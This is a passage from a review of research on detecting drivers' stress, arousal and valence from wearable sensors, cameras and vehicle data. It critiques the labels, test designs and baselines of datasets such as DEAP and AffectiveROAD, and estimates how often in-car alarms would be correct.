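Many researchers therefore use the situation as the label. Studies using the MIT Driver Stress dataset, recorded on roads around Boston, usually assume that stress rises from rest to city driving. *Personalized Driver Stress Detection with Multi-task Neural Networks using Physiological Signals* (2017) used these data but advised caution, because no self-ratings from the drivers are publicly available. City driving also involves more braking, turning and looking around. A model could score well by recognising those activities, even if the driver knew the route and felt relaxed.

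Simulators allow more precise labels. Avramidis and colleagues recorded the exact start time of each event, such as a crash ahead or a van that kept stopping. But drivers met the planned conditions for sudden braking only 34 times out of 75. The labels also don't show whether drivers found the events stressful.

Another option is to measure cortisol, a stress hormone, in saliva, as ForDigitStress did for its mock interviews. This doesn't depend on memory or honesty, but cortisol changes over many minutes, so it could not label a near miss lasting five seconds. For the same reason, ForDigitStress recommends using only the later part of the period after the interview as stress-free data.

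Observers can also rate a driver's emotions from video, if the driver's face shows them. In *FEEL*, models trained on expert annotations had an F1 score of up to 0.76 against people's own ratings, while models trained on labels based on the situation reached only 0.63. This favours observers, but only one of the 19 datasets, ForDigitStress, had expert annotations, and its participants were being interviewed rather than driving.

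Short self-ratings soon after an event are probably the best of these labels for a system meant to estimate feelings, despite the bias towards calm moments. Road type is the easiest to collect at scale but the least informative, since a navigation system can already distinguish a city street from a motorway.

### From the laboratory to daily life

*FEEL* also tests models across settings. The best model trained on laboratory data had an F1 score of 0.76 in its tests outside the laboratory, which included recordings from daily life. Models trained on some daily-life datasets and tested on another scored at most 0.49. The first result is encouraging for laboratory datasets but hard to trust, because daily-life data should prepare a model for daily life at least as well as laboratory data does.

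The difference may come from how the researchers ran the tests. They used only two kinds of model for tests within a setting but several more for tests between settings, and reported the highest score. Trying more models makes a high top score more likely. F1 can also be high when one class is much more common than the other, as in the example of a program that always answers "high". None of the 19 datasets was DEAP, and none came from driving.

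Hagos and colleagues' network reached 99% on WESAD, but they did not test whether a model trained on one dataset works on another. They acknowledge that the network may have partly recognised patterns specific to the WESAD experiment.

Tests that do include DEAP mostly use EEG and pair it with other datasets recorded while people watched videos. *Towards Practical Emotion Recognition* (2025), for example, tests transfer between DEAP and SEED, in which people watched films. The most favourable results come from Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dataset Joint Pre-training of Emotional EEG Enables Generalizable Affective Computing*. They pretrained an EEG model on five video datasets, then trained a small classifier on a quarter of DEAP's participants and tested it on the rest. The classifier was right 71.7% of the time, against 55.5% for one using simple EEG features. Because they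 split the ratings at the median, guessing would be right about half the time.

That is a real improvement for people the classifier had not seen before, but its training data came from others who had watched the same 40 videos. Zhang and colleagues had also pretrained the model to produce similar outputs for two people at the same moment of the same video. The classifier could therefore do well by recognising a clip from the brain's response to its sounds and pictures, then predicting how people usually rate that clip. This would not work in a car, because no one else will have rated the same minute of the same journey. Accuracy also varied widely across six random divisions of the participants, with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

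### The same person months later

A carmaker might avoid some of these problems by training a separate model on each owner's data. But the relationship between an owner's physiological signals and emotions may change over time, and DEAP cannot be used to test this because it contains only one recording session per person.

Sakimura and colleagues tested this at Toyota Central R&D Labs. They recruited 24 office workers aged 25 to 64, who wore an E4 wristband during working hours from November 2023 to February 2024. All but five wore it again from April to July. The smartwatch prompts provided the arousal labels. Noise spoiled almost half the data, and only six people had enough high and low ratings in both periods for the main analysis.

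For each of the six, the researchers trained models on 90 ratings per period, using heart rate, skin temperature, earlier movement, and the minimum and maximum skin conductance. They repeated this 100 times with different samples. The table shows the averages.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | First period | 77.1% | 0.586 |
| First period | Second period | 71.6% | 0.548 |
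| Second period | Second period | 73.1% | 0.568 |
| Both periods | Second period | 73.4% | 0.571 |

The researchers emphasise that accuracy fell from 77.1% to 71.6% when they tested a winter model in early summer. Even a model trained on early-summer data reached only 73.1%, so most of the fall came from that period being harder to predict. Using the winter model instead lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, a small difference to find in six people.

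The AUROCs are a bigger concern. The best was 0.586, compared with 0.5 for guessing, even with personal models, recent data and people who had been sitting still. The accuracy looks much better, probably because most ratings were low in arousal.

In the study, heart rate had the most stable relationship with arousal, and minimum skin conductance the least stable. For two of the six people, minimum skin conductance had almost no influence on the estimate in the first period but a strong influence in the second. Warmer weather may explain this, since heat also makes people sweat. Sakimura and colleagues suggest updating models at least every five months, but they acknowledge that this figure comes from the timing of their two recording periods. They didn't test other intervals.

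### PhysioWave on DEAP and a driving simulator

In *PhysioWave*, Chen, Orlandi and colleagues (2025) tested one method on both DEAP and a driving dataset, but this may not show that results from one carry over to the other. PhysioWave is a design for pretrained models of bodily signals. Each model splits a signal into slower and faster components, hides some of the most energetic sections, and learns to reconstruct them from the rest. The team pretrained one model on 182 GB of ECG recordings, mostly from patients, and another on 823 GB of muscle recordings from people moving their hands or typing.

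They then combined these models with an existing EEG model for each dataset. They left the pretrained models unchanged and trained only small classifiers and the weights for combining their outputs. The driving dataset, MPDB, has recordings of 35 people in a simulator.

| | DEAP | MPDB |
|---|---|---|
| What the model classified | Valence and arousal | Five driving manoeuvres |
| EEG model | EEGPT | LaBraM |
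| Accuracy with EEG alone | 79.1% valence, 81.3% arousal | 70.4% |
| Accuracy with all signals | 85.2% valence, 88.6% arousal | 74.9% |

Chen and colleagues did not train a classifier on one dataset and test it on the other, and they could not have done so directly because the tasks are unrelated. The MPDB classifier distinguished smooth driving, accelerating, slowing down, changing lanes and turning. A car already has most of that information from its pedals and steering, and muscle signals could identify a turn without containing any information about emotion.

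The DEAP results also call for caution. The researchers kept different people in the training, validation and test sets, which is sound, but 20% of DEAP's participants is only about six people. They describe combining EEG with their heart and muscle models, yet DEAP's published files have no ECG, and their own list of datasets includes only EEG and muscle activity for it. They also list DEAP at 128 readings a second, which is too few to capture anything faster than 64 cycles a second, and much of the muscle activity their model learned from is faster than that.

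PhysioWave is evidence that general pretraining on heart and muscle signals can help with two separate tasks. To test whether DEAP helps recognise drivers' emotions, researchers could train a valence and arousal classifier on DEAP, then run it unchanged on drivers who had rated their own feelings.

### What DEAP is still good for

DEAP's users value it because teams working with the same recordings can compare methods and find each other's mistakes. Khan and colleagues, for example, traced high accuracies to shuffled pieces of recordings. With sound tests, DEAP can still show which method works best for seated people watching videos, but the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Prajod and colleagues describe earlier work in which deep networks did best when trained and tested on the same stress dataset, but did worse than simpler models when tested on a different one. A carmaker that chose the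 most accurate model on DEAP might therefore choose one that does worse than others in a moving car.

DEAP can also contribute to pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues tested their EEG model on a dataset from the SEED series, accuracy rose with each dataset they added to the pretraining, including DEAP. Pretraining on all of them gave accuracy 8.6 points higher than pretraining on the best single dataset. The case for pretraining on DEAP is much weaker for wearable sensors, because it has only about 21 hours of recordings. Alchieri and colleagues pretrained their skin conductance model on more than 20,000 hours of recordings from wristbands, the kind of sensor a driver might wear.

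Comparing sensors is the use of DEAP that carries over best to cars. Because DEAP contains simultaneous recordings of the brain, face, skin, pulse and breathing, researchers can leave out one sensor and measure how accuracy changes for the same people and clips. Comparisons between datasets can't isolate a sensor's effect, because the people and equipment also differ. The size of the effect may change on the road, for instance if drivers smile less than people watching clips. A carmaker could still use DEAP to decide which sensors are worth trying, then measure their accuracy on drivers.

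## What experiments with drivers have measured

Researchers were recording drivers' heartbeats and sweating long before DEAP appeared. Most of these experiments tried to detect stress, and fewer studied arousal and valence. Their accuracies range from little better than guessing to 97%, and much of that range comes from differences in labels and test design.

### Rest, highway and city in Boston

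The best-known experiment is reported in Healey and Picard's *Detecting Stress During Real-World Driving Tasks Using Physiological Sensors* (2005). Drivers followed a set route of more than 20 miles on roads around Boston. They wore chest electrodes for an ECG, a breathing belt, electrodes on the left shoulder for muscle activity, and skin conductance sensors on the left hand and foot. Nine people completed 27 drives, 24 of which gave complete data. Koelstra and colleagues counted 24 people in this dataset, but three of the nine drivers made seven trips each and the other six made one.

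Healey and Picard used three conditions to represent low, medium and high stress. For low stress, drivers sat in a garage with their eyes closed and the engine idling. For medium stress, they drove along an uninterrupted stretch of highway in light traffic. For high stress, they drove down a busy main street with stop-and-go traffic, cyclists and jaywalkers. The researchers took 112 five-minute segments, 36 from rest and 38 from each kind of road, and calculated 22 features for each. They adjusted the signals to each driver's rest period.

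They then trained a simple classifier on 111 segments, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every segment. It was 97.4% accurate and made three mistakes, all of them confusing highway and city segments. This was a test on known drivers, because the training data normally included other segments from the same person, often from the same drive.

In the MIT thesis *Wearable and Automotive Systems for Affect Recognition from Physiology*, which is based on the same recordings, Healey (2000) also tested the classifier on new drivers. Healey left out each of the three regular drivers in turn, then everyone who had driven only once. Accuracy ranged from 90% to 97%, compared with 96% in the thesis's version of the segment-by-segment test. Emotion models usually lose far more accuracy on new people. However, every new driver here had sat still for 15 minutes before setting off, which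 gave the researchers a good baseline but is something few motorists would be willing to do.

Part of the task was also easy. A program that could only distinguish sitting with closed eyes from driving, and labelled all driving "city", would be right for 74 of the 112 segments, or 66%. Distinguishing highway from city driving is harder, and the classifier was right for 73 of the 76 driving segments.

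City driving also involves more movement, so Healey checked whether movement alone could explain the result. A classifier that used only shoulder muscle activity was right 69% of the time, far less often than one that used all the signals. Healey also cites an earlier road study by Helander, in which skin conductance followed brake pressure more than twice as closely as muscle activity did. Helander took this as a sign that skin conductance reflects the mental difficulty of traffic. Both findings make muscular effort a less likely explanation, but neither separates stress from the concentration needed on a busy street.

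In questionnaires after each drive, drivers on average rated rest as the least stressful condition and the city as the most, which supported the three levels. Individual segments could still be mislabelled. One driver needed the toilet during the second rest period and was visibly agitated, although that period was labelled "low stress". Most later researchers cannot check for such cases because the public version of the dataset, PhysioNet's *Stress Recognition in Automobile Drivers* (2008), has recordings from 17 drives but no stress ratings.

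### From five minutes to one second

A five-minute window is too long to catch a reaction to a single incident. Healey and Picard expected a system based on it to lag the driver's state by one to three minutes. Healey therefore also tried one-minute segments, classifying 545 of them from 13 drives into four levels of stress. Classification was correct 62% of the time with the best single feature and 81% with a set of seven features. A k-nearest neighbours classifier with automatic feature selection reached 89%.

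That last figure is probably too high. The training data could include minutes next to the ones being tested, from the same drive, and the program chose its features by their accuracy in the same test. Both faults also inflated many results on DEAP. The labels were also coarse. Healey gave each kind of driving event, such as passing a toll booth, the median rating from all the questionnaires, so drivers who reacted differently to the same kind of event would have had the same label.

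For a finer measure, two people watched videos of 16 drives and counted possible signs of stress in every second, including stops, turns, bumps in the road and movements of the head or eyes. The researchers smoothed these counts over 100 seconds and compared them with the body signals. Healey found average correlations of about 0.63 for skin conductance on the hand and 0.41 for heart rate.

The correlations varied widely between drives. For skin conductance, they ranged from −0.07 to 0.85, and one driver's was 0.13 on one day and 0.59 on another. A carmaker therefore could not assume that a signal that worked well for a driver one day would work well the next. The video counts mostly record what the driver and car were doing, so a high correlation is better evidence that skin conductance tracks the demands of driving than that it tracks distress.

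### One method on three sets of roads

Lopez-Martinez, El-Haouij and Picard (2019), in *Detection of Real-world Driving-induced Affective State Using Physiological Signals*, tested whether it helps to allow for differences between drives. They used skin conductance and heart rate from three public datasets, each with a different kind of label:

- The Boston data had labels based on the driving condition.
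- HciLab has recordings of 10 people driving their own cars around Stuttgart. Afterwards, the drivers watched videos of their journeys and rated their workload.
- AffectiveROAD has 13 drives by 10 people in Tunisia, who followed the Boston protocol with sensors on both wrists. An observer in the back seat rated the driver's stress continuously with a slider, and the driver later corrected the ratings while watching a video.

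AffectiveROAD probably has the best labels of the three, because they change from moment to moment and the driver has checked them. But they still depend on what the observer noticed, since a driver may be reluctant to contradict a rating already on the screen.

The researchers calculated features from 30-second windows, starting a new one every 15 seconds. They left out the middle level of stress or workload and kept equal numbers of high and low windows, so guessing would be right half the time. They grouped drives with similar bodily responses by comparing each drive's average features across its high-stress windows in the training data. They then trained a model for each group, using a method that let the models share what they had in common and give different weights to skin conductance and heart rate.

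| Dataset | Windows | Best standard model | New method, one group | New method, two or three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2,102 | 85% | 91% | 93% |
| HciLab | 194 | 64% | 65% | 71% |
| AffectiveROAD | 1,504 | 70% | 74% | 83% |

Grouping the drives helped most on AffectiveROAD, where it added nine points. It added only two on the Boston data, where most of the improvement came from the new method itself. The models generally gave more weight to skin conductance than to heart rate.

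The 93% accuracy for Boston is less impressive than the older 97%, even though it comes from much shorter windows. With highway driving left out, the model only had to distinguish city driving from sitting with closed eyes, two conditions that Healey and Picard's classifier had never confused.

None of these accuracies applies to a new driver. To assign a drive to a group, the method needs labelled data from that same drive, so a car would need a record of when its driver had been stressed before it could estimate stress for the rest of the journey. Successive windows also shared 15 seconds of signal, and the paper describes no step to prevent overlapping windows from being split between the training and test data. For HciLab, Lopez-Martinez and colleagues report 71% accuracy, but give the same model a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.48. With equal numbers of high and low windows, those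 values would mean an accuracy of about 46%.

### Four months of ordinary driving

Set routes and observers make a drive different from an ordinary commute. For *The Empathetic Car* (2021), Liu, Koch and colleagues gave nine employees of one company the same type of car and let them drive as usual for four months, mostly around Stuttgart. After cleaning the data, they had 675.6 hours, including business trips and holidays.

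Their main model estimated valence and the levels of six emotions and a neutral state without using body signals. It used steering, braking, acceleration and speed data from the car's internal network, and the number and size of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians from a road-facing camera. It also used the time of day and the day of the week.

The labels came from a second camera, which filmed the driver's face. Commercial software from Affectiva scored each frame for every emotion and gave it a valence between −100 and 100. Liu and colleagues averaged the scores over each 10-minute segment and labelled it high or low depending on whether its average was above the driver's own median. This made the two classes almost equal in size, so random guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.5.

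For valence, the model had an F1 score of 0.711 on known drivers and 0.624 on new ones. Averaged over all eight measures, the scores were 0.710 and 0.592. For fear and surprise in new drivers, the model did no better than guessing.

The score for new drivers is more trustworthy than the score for known drivers. To test known drivers, Liu and colleagues divided each person's segments at random, so the model might train on the first and third 10 minutes of a journey and be tested on the second. All three segments could share the same traffic, weather and mood. To test new drivers, they trained the model only on other people's journeys.

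Nobody asked the drivers how they felt, so the score of 0.624 measures how well the model agreed with software that rates facial expressions. The software rated the drivers' expressions as unpleasant more often than pleasant, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the demands of driving. Because the model was given the time of day and sunrise and sunset information, it could in principle have learned when drivers squint into a low sun.

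The method suits moods better than sudden reactions. It worked best with 10-minute segments, less well with two- or five-minute ones, and worst with a single estimate for a whole trip. Scores for drivers outside the training data stopped improving once that data included four people. Adding more colleagues from the same company might therefore have made little difference, though adding people with different jobs, ages or cars might have improved the scores.

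### Calm or not calm in Duluth

A team in Duluth, Minnesota, recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30, mostly students, for *Detecting Emotional Arousal and Aggressive Driving Using Neural Networks* (Nahid, Tila and Seecharan, 2024). The participants wore an Empatica E4, a wristband they could wear in their own cars, on trips of about five miles and reported their mood after each one. The researchers had complete data for 83 trips. They trained a neural network on skin conductance from 70% of the trips, and it classified arousal correctly in 65% of the rest.

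The paper doesn't give the majority baseline for that test, but the reported precision and recall, both 0.73, allow an estimate. If these are for the "aroused" class, about 65% of the test trips must have had that label, and a program that always predicted "aroused" would have been as accurate as the network.

Nahid's master's thesis, *A Machine Learning Approach to Predict Emotional Arousal and Aggressive Driving* (2025), describes a larger study with 25 drivers and 116 trips. It added heart rate and combined the votes of four classifiers. Accuracy was again 65%, this time with a known baseline. Drivers were "not aroused" on 66 trips, so always predicting "not aroused" would be correct 57% of the time. The model classified about nine more trips correctly than this baseline.

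With only 116 trips, the standard error of the accuracy is about four and a half percentage points, so much of that gain could be luck. Nahid also chose the number of features that gave the highest accuracy in the same kind of test, which tends to inflate the result. The test divided the data by trip, not by driver, so it measures accuracy for drivers whose other trips may have been in the training data.

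The label is also a poor measure of arousal. In both studies, the researchers counted "stressed", "angry", "happy" and "fatigued" as aroused, and only "calm" as not aroused, although fatigue normally belongs at the low end of the arousal scale. A fatigued driver and an angry driver would therefore have had the same label, even though their skin conductance would probably differ from a calm driver's in opposite directions. A better label might have produced higher accuracy.

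In the earlier study, the researchers also separated the peaks in each trip's skin conductance from the flat stretches by hand. They then calculated features for each part and the differences between them. An automatic system in a car would have to find the peaks itself, and on a bumpy road movement would cause some of them.

### Timed events in a Toyota-funded simulator

Driving in a simulator is less realistic than driving on a road, but researchers can control the events. Avramidis and colleagues, from the University of Southern California and Toyota, used a simulator to test whether a model detects reactions to particular events or only the passing of time. They analysed 44 sessions with 31 people aged 20 to 45, who sat in front of three screens with a steering wheel and pedals. Sensors recorded an ECG at the chest, pulse at a fingertip, skin conductance on the palm, breathing, and temperature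 at the tip of the nose.

After a short practice drive, drivers went through three phases: free driving, stressful events and recovery. The events were meant to cause impatience, surprise or irritation. In the impatience events, drivers had to follow a slow pace car against the clock, wait behind a delivery van that kept stopping, and pass through roadworks. The surprise events were a crash and an exploding barrel. The irritation events were dense fog, a pair of slow cars blocking the way, and a driver ahead who braked without warning.

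The model was a gradient boosting classifier, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. It used 23 features calculated from 20-second windows that moved forward one second at a time. Each test was on a person whose data was not used in training.

As the comparison with DEAP has already shown, the AUROC of 0.768 for telling the stressful phase from free driving partly reflected elapsed time. The stress-free recovery phase scored even higher, at 0.803. How much of this drift got through depended on the baseline that the researchers used to adjust the signals:

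| Baseline | Stressful phase against free driving | Recovery against free driving | Soon after an event against other moments in the stressful phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minute of free driving | 0.768 | 0.803 | 0.587 |
| Earlier practice drive | 0.610 | 0.583 | 0.554 |
| All of free driving and the stressful phase | 0.665 | 0.634 | 0.661 |

The last column is the best measure of a reaction to events. To check it, the researchers shifted the event times within the phase but kept the gaps between them. The AUROC fell to 0.519, so the model was not simply using how far into the phase each window came.

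Only the first two baselines would be available to a car in time, and they gave AUROCs of 0.587 and 0.554. For the practice drive, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.488 to 0.610, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is discouraging for a carmaker planning to use an earlier journey as a baseline, particularly because the practice drive took place on the same day with the same electrodes.

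### Which events the model could detect

Using the whole-session baseline, Avramidis and colleagues measured how well the model distinguished the moments after each kind of event from other moments in the stressful phase. The AUROC was highest for the van that kept stopping, at 0.785, followed by 0.736 for the crash, 0.710 for the slow pace car and 0.691 for the timer, all significantly better than chance. The model could not detect fog or sudden braking.

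The events that worked were either long or dramatic. A van that stops repeatedly gives skin conductance and temperature time to change, while a single touch of the brakes may be over before either changes. Sudden braking may also have scored badly because the planned situation arose in fewer than half of cases. The team left out the exploding barrel because it came at the end.

Drivers also got used to the events. In 12 of 14 sessions, the model's stress estimate was lower at the second set of roadworks than at the first. Drift would have raised the estimates over time, so this fall is some of the best evidence in the study that the model detected a real reaction. A driver who passes the same roadworks every morning may therefore soon stop producing a detectable response.

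In the comparison within the stressful phase, nose temperature alone had an AUROC of 0.651, skin conductance 0.624 and the heart signals 0.576. Breathing, at 0.528, was not significantly better than chance. Combining all the sensors was not significantly better than using nose temperature alone. A wristband cannot measure nose temperature, so a system that relied on one would lose the most useful signal. A thermal camera might supply it, but the study did not test one.

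Removing the drift also changed which features the model relied on. Brief skin responses and the range of heart rate together accounted for 34% of its decisions, up from 9%. Average heart rate, the slow level of skin conductance and the rate of change in temperature together accounted for 18%, down from 44%. Average nose temperature remained the most influential feature. The model's greater reliance on brief skin responses is a problem for wearables, because the wristband in Peeters and colleagues' test counted them poorly.

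The labels record events, not feelings, so the model may have detected general arousal or the extra work of driving, as Avramidis and colleagues acknowledge. A driver waiting behind the van could have been furious, bored or busy looking for a gap.

### Do faces show that people feel unsafe?

A camera avoids the problems of wearing a sensor, but it can detect an emotion only if the face shows it. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) tested this in a moving simulator of a self-driving car. On each ride, the car took a bend and then braked for a stop sign. It drove either calmly or more aggressively, and on some rides a pedestrian crossed in front of it. The 32 participants turned a knob throughout to rate their comfort from 0 to 10.

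Comfort, as rated with the knob, fell during the bend and the braking and recovered afterwards. It fell further with aggressive driving, and the pedestrian roughly doubled that larger fall. With the calm style, the pedestrian made no significant difference.

The researchers then used software to analyse facial expressions during the most uncomfortable ride, for the 24 people with usable data. It rated 15 of them as neutral throughout. Of the nine who showed a reaction, eight looked happy at some point and four looked surprised. Fear was never anyone's dominant expression. On a repeat of the same ride, only one person reacted in the same way and as strongly.

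Software is sometimes poor at recognising fear, and this program tends to misclassify it as sadness or surprise, so van Elburg and colleagues watched the videos themselves. They found no obvious reactions that the program had missed. They also describe an earlier simulator study in which software classified 94% of more than 31,000 images as neutral and none as fearful. The participants were passengers in a simulator and knew that they could not be hurt, so real danger might produce clearer expressions. However, detecting discomfort only in real danger would not help much in making ordinary rides more pleasant.

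The result also casts doubt on the labels in the four-month study around Stuttgart. If people smile or look blank when they feel unsafe, software that estimates valence from facial expressions will sometimes label an unpleasant moment as pleasant or neutral, and a model could match every label and still be wrong about what the driver felt.

### Body signals against vehicle data

Liu and colleagues tested whether a wearable adds anything to the information the car already has. Their drivers wore a heart monitor for two weeks, so only about 65 hours of data were available for comparing heart rate variability with vehicle and traffic data. The table gives F1 scores from this smaller set.

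| Data | Valence, known drivers | Valence, new drivers | Average of all eight measures, known drivers | Average of all eight measures, new drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's internal network | 0.667 | 0.479 | 0.641 | 0.525 |
| Camera facing the road | 0.610 | 0.502 | 0.634 | 0.518 |
| Heart monitor | 0.625 | 0.457 | 0.590 | 0.490 |

On average, the vehicle data did better than the heart data for known drivers. For new drivers, neither was much better than guessing. The researchers tried several classifiers on the heart data and reported the best, so the comparison was fair to the heart method in that respect. But they didn't measure skin conductance, which earlier driving studies had found more useful than heart rate. The emotion labels also came from facial expressions, which may favour whichever data best predict when a driver will squint or concentrate.

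van Elburg and colleagues did include skin conductance. They trained a network to predict the knob rating from five seconds of data, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within one point of the rating near the middle of the scale or two points at the ends. Skin conductance alone was right 55.5% of the time, the car's acceleration 62.9% and the two together 65.1%.

That test favoured predictions from the car's motion, because the simulator replayed the same movements on every ride with a given driving style, so the test data contained near copies of the training data. A model could learn how people usually rate a particular second of the bend, much as an EEG model can do well by recognising a familiar video clip. That knowledge would be useless on a new road. Skin conductance, by contrast, differed from person to person. In a further test on 14 new participants, the model's predictions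 from skin conductance correlated positively with every person's ratings, significantly so for 11 of them. Predictions from motion correlated more strongly, but the ride was again the same.

A third comparison comes from the Toyota-funded simulator, where Avramidis and colleagues examined vehicle data one measure at a time, without training a model. Variability in steering distinguished the moments after an event from other moments with an AUROC of 0.625, close to the 0.661 from all the body sensors combined. Events that caused larger bodily responses also caused larger changes in steering, with a correlation of 0.42 across the 16 people who had enough events for the analysis. Stress may make people steer less smoothly, or the extra steering may change the body signals. Either way, the two sources overlap, so a wearable may add less new information than its accuracy alone suggests.

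Overall, vehicle data did slightly better in these three comparisons, and the car already collects most of it. The results are not conclusive, because none of the comparisons tested skin conductance against vehicle data on real roads using drivers' own ratings as labels.

### Known drivers and new ones

The table below lists results for stress, arousal and valence separately, and shows whether the drivers tested were new or had data in the training set. The rows use different measures and labels, so each result is best compared with the baseline beside it. Accuracy is highest for stress in both groups of drivers, but the highest stress results come from distinguishing driving from sitting still. The arousal result covers only drivers whose data were in the training set. For valence in new drivers, only the model based on vehicle and traffic data did better than guessing, and its labels came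 from the drivers' faces.

| State | Experiment | What the model had to distinguish | Signals | Known drivers | New drivers | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Healey and Picard; Healey | Rest, highway or city | Heart, skin, breathing, muscle | 96–97% | 90–97% | 34% |
| Stress | Lopez-Martinez and colleagues, Boston | Rest or city | Skin, heart | 93% | Not tested | 50% |
| Stress | Lopez-Martinez and colleagues, AffectiveROAD | High or low stress rating | Skin, heart | 83% | Not tested | 50% |
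| Workload | Lopez-Martinez and colleagues, HciLab | High or low workload rating | Skin, heart | 71% | Not tested | 50% |
| Stress | Avramidis and colleagues | Soon after a stressful event or not | Heart, skin, breathing, temperature | Not tested | AUROC 0.554–0.661 | 0.5 |
| Arousal | Nahid | Calm trip or not | Skin and heart at the wrist | 65% | Not tested | 57% |
| Valence | Liu and colleagues, 65 hours | Face more or less pleasant than usual | Heart | F1 0.625 | F1 0.457 | About 0.5 |
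| Valence | Liu and colleagues, all data | Face more or less pleasant than usual | Vehicle and traffic | F1 0.711 | F1 0.624 | About 0.5 |

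## What a car does with the estimate and how often it would be wrong

The accuracy a car needs depends on what it does with the estimate. An estimate that is right 70% of the time may be good enough for choosing a song but not for reporting a driver to an employer. Halin and colleagues note that research on driver monitoring deals almost exclusively with detecting the driver's state, not with deciding how to respond to it.

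### Proposed responses and what they require

Healey and Picard judged that none of their signals changed quickly enough to help control the vehicle, but they thought a delay of one to three minutes was acceptable for adjusting the cabin. The car could send calls to voicemail, reduce the navigation display to essential information and turn down the music when stress was high, and offer more entertainment when it was low.

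Later proposals include coloured lighting, a change in the car's tone of voice, prompts to breathe slowly, suggestions to take a break and alerts to a fleet manager. The requirements in the table are rough judgements, not published standards.

| Response | Acceptable delay | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back calls and messages | Seconds at a junction, a minute or two in long queues | Moderate for stress or workload; a mistake usually only delays a message |
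| Change music or lighting | A few minutes | Moderate, but the estimate must include valence, or the car may try to calm a happy driver |
| Change the car's voice | About a minute, without frequent switching | High for both valence and arousal, because the wrong voice may make driving worse |
| Prompt slow breathing | Under a minute | High, because the prompt competes with the road for attention |
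| Suggest a break | Ten minutes or more | Moderate, but for fatigue or lasting stress, not brief anger |
| Alert a fleet manager | Hours, if the alert is only for later review | Very high, because a mistake could harm the driver's career |

Some evidence supports reducing a person's tasks under stress, though it comes from a simulation of pilots' work. Healey and Picard describe an experiment in which a neural network used heart, brain, eye and breathing signals to detect high demand. The simulation then switched off two of the subtasks, and errors fell by 33%. People with fewer tasks have fewer chances to make mistakes, so the benefit may have had little to do with when the subtasks were switched off. Switching off the same subtasks at random moments would have tested this.

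### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a driver is angry for three minutes of a one-hour journey and the car makes one estimate a minute. The real time spent angry will vary with the driver and the traffic. If the detector is right for 70% of angry minutes and 70% of calm ones, it gives 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 true alarms and 57 × 0.3 = 17.1 false ones, so only about 11% of its alarms are correct.

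The general formula is

share of alarms that are correct = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

where p is the share of minutes in which the driver is angry, s is the share of angry minutes that the detector identifies, and c is the share of calm minutes that it correctly leaves alone. The table shows how much the result depends on p.

| Time spent angry | Detector's accuracy on both classes | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
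|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes in 1 hour | 70% | 2.1 | 17.1 | 11% |
| 3 minutes in 1 hour | 95% | 2.9 | 2.9 | 50% |
| 15 minutes in 1 hour | 70% | 10.5 | 13.5 | 44% |
| 3 minutes in 10 hours | 95% | 2.9 | 29.9 | 9% |

Even with the 95% detector, half the alarms on the one-hour journey are false. The detector is also no more accurate than the majority baseline of labelling every minute calm, because 95% of the minutes are calm.

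Measured performance may be nearer the lower figure. Avramidis and colleagues' best AUROC for reactions to individual events was 0.661. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for the two classes, a detector with that AUROC would classify about 62% of each class correctly. On the one-hour journey, about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

In a fleet of 50 drivers, each on the road for eight hours a day, the 70% detector would send the manager about 6,800 false alarms and 840 true ones daily. The 95% detector would still send about 1,100 false alarms.

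### Waiting for several estimates to agree

A car could reduce false alarms by responding only when several estimates agree. Suppose it divides the hour into 20 three-minute blocks, and the driver is angry for exactly one of them. If errors in different minutes are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The table compares two rules, counting at most one alarm per block.

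| Rule | Detector's accuracy | Chance of catching the anger | False alarms an hour | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three minutes agree | 70% | 78% | 4.1 | 16% |
| All three minutes agree | 70% | 34% | 0.5 | 40% |
| Two of three minutes agree | 95% | 99% | 0.1 | 88% |
| All three minutes agree | 95% | 86% | 0.002 | Over 99% |

Waiting helps the 95% detector a great deal. The 70% detector also becomes much less of a nuisance if it must detect anger in all three minutes, but it then misses two-thirds of angry spells.

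In practice, errors are not independent. Strong sun or a loose electrode can affect every estimate for several minutes. Healey and Picard note that the body may take seconds or minutes to recover from a stressful event, and they allowed about 100 seconds for a skin conductance response to fade. Neighbouring one-minute windows can therefore contain the same response.

Suppose one false alarm raises the chance of another in the next minute from 30% to 80%, and correct alarms persist to the same degree. Requiring all three minutes to agree then leaves about 3.6 false alarms an hour, and only 14% of alarms are correct, which is barely better than acting on every estimate. Overlapping windows make the problem worse. In Avramidis and colleagues' experiment, each window shared 19 of its 20 seconds with the one before, so three agreeing estimates in a row would provide little more evidence than one.

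Waiting also delays the alarm, which in this example comes at the end of the third minute, just as the anger ends. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers five kilometres in that time. The method therefore suits a low mood that lasts for a whole commute better than anger at another driver.

### Matching the car's voice to the driver

Most experiments on how cars respond to drivers' emotions don't require the car to detect the emotion. The researchers induce an emotion, or assume one, and then choose the response themselves. The results show what a car might achieve if its estimates were always right.

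In *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (2005), Jonsson, Nass and colleagues showed 40 adults five minutes of either happy or upsetting film clips, then had them play a driving game for about 15 minutes. A recorded "virtual passenger" made 36 remarks, such as asking how the car was performing. Half the drivers in each mood heard the remarks in an energetic voice, and half heard the same words in a subdued one.

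Drivers who heard a car voice that matched their mood had fewer than half as many accidents as the others, and they talked to it more. The difference in accidents was only just statistically significant, and each combination of mood and voice had only about ten drivers. Matched drivers also tended to respond faster to a horn, though not significantly. Every driver heard a voice, so the experiment can't show whether a matching voice is safer than silence.

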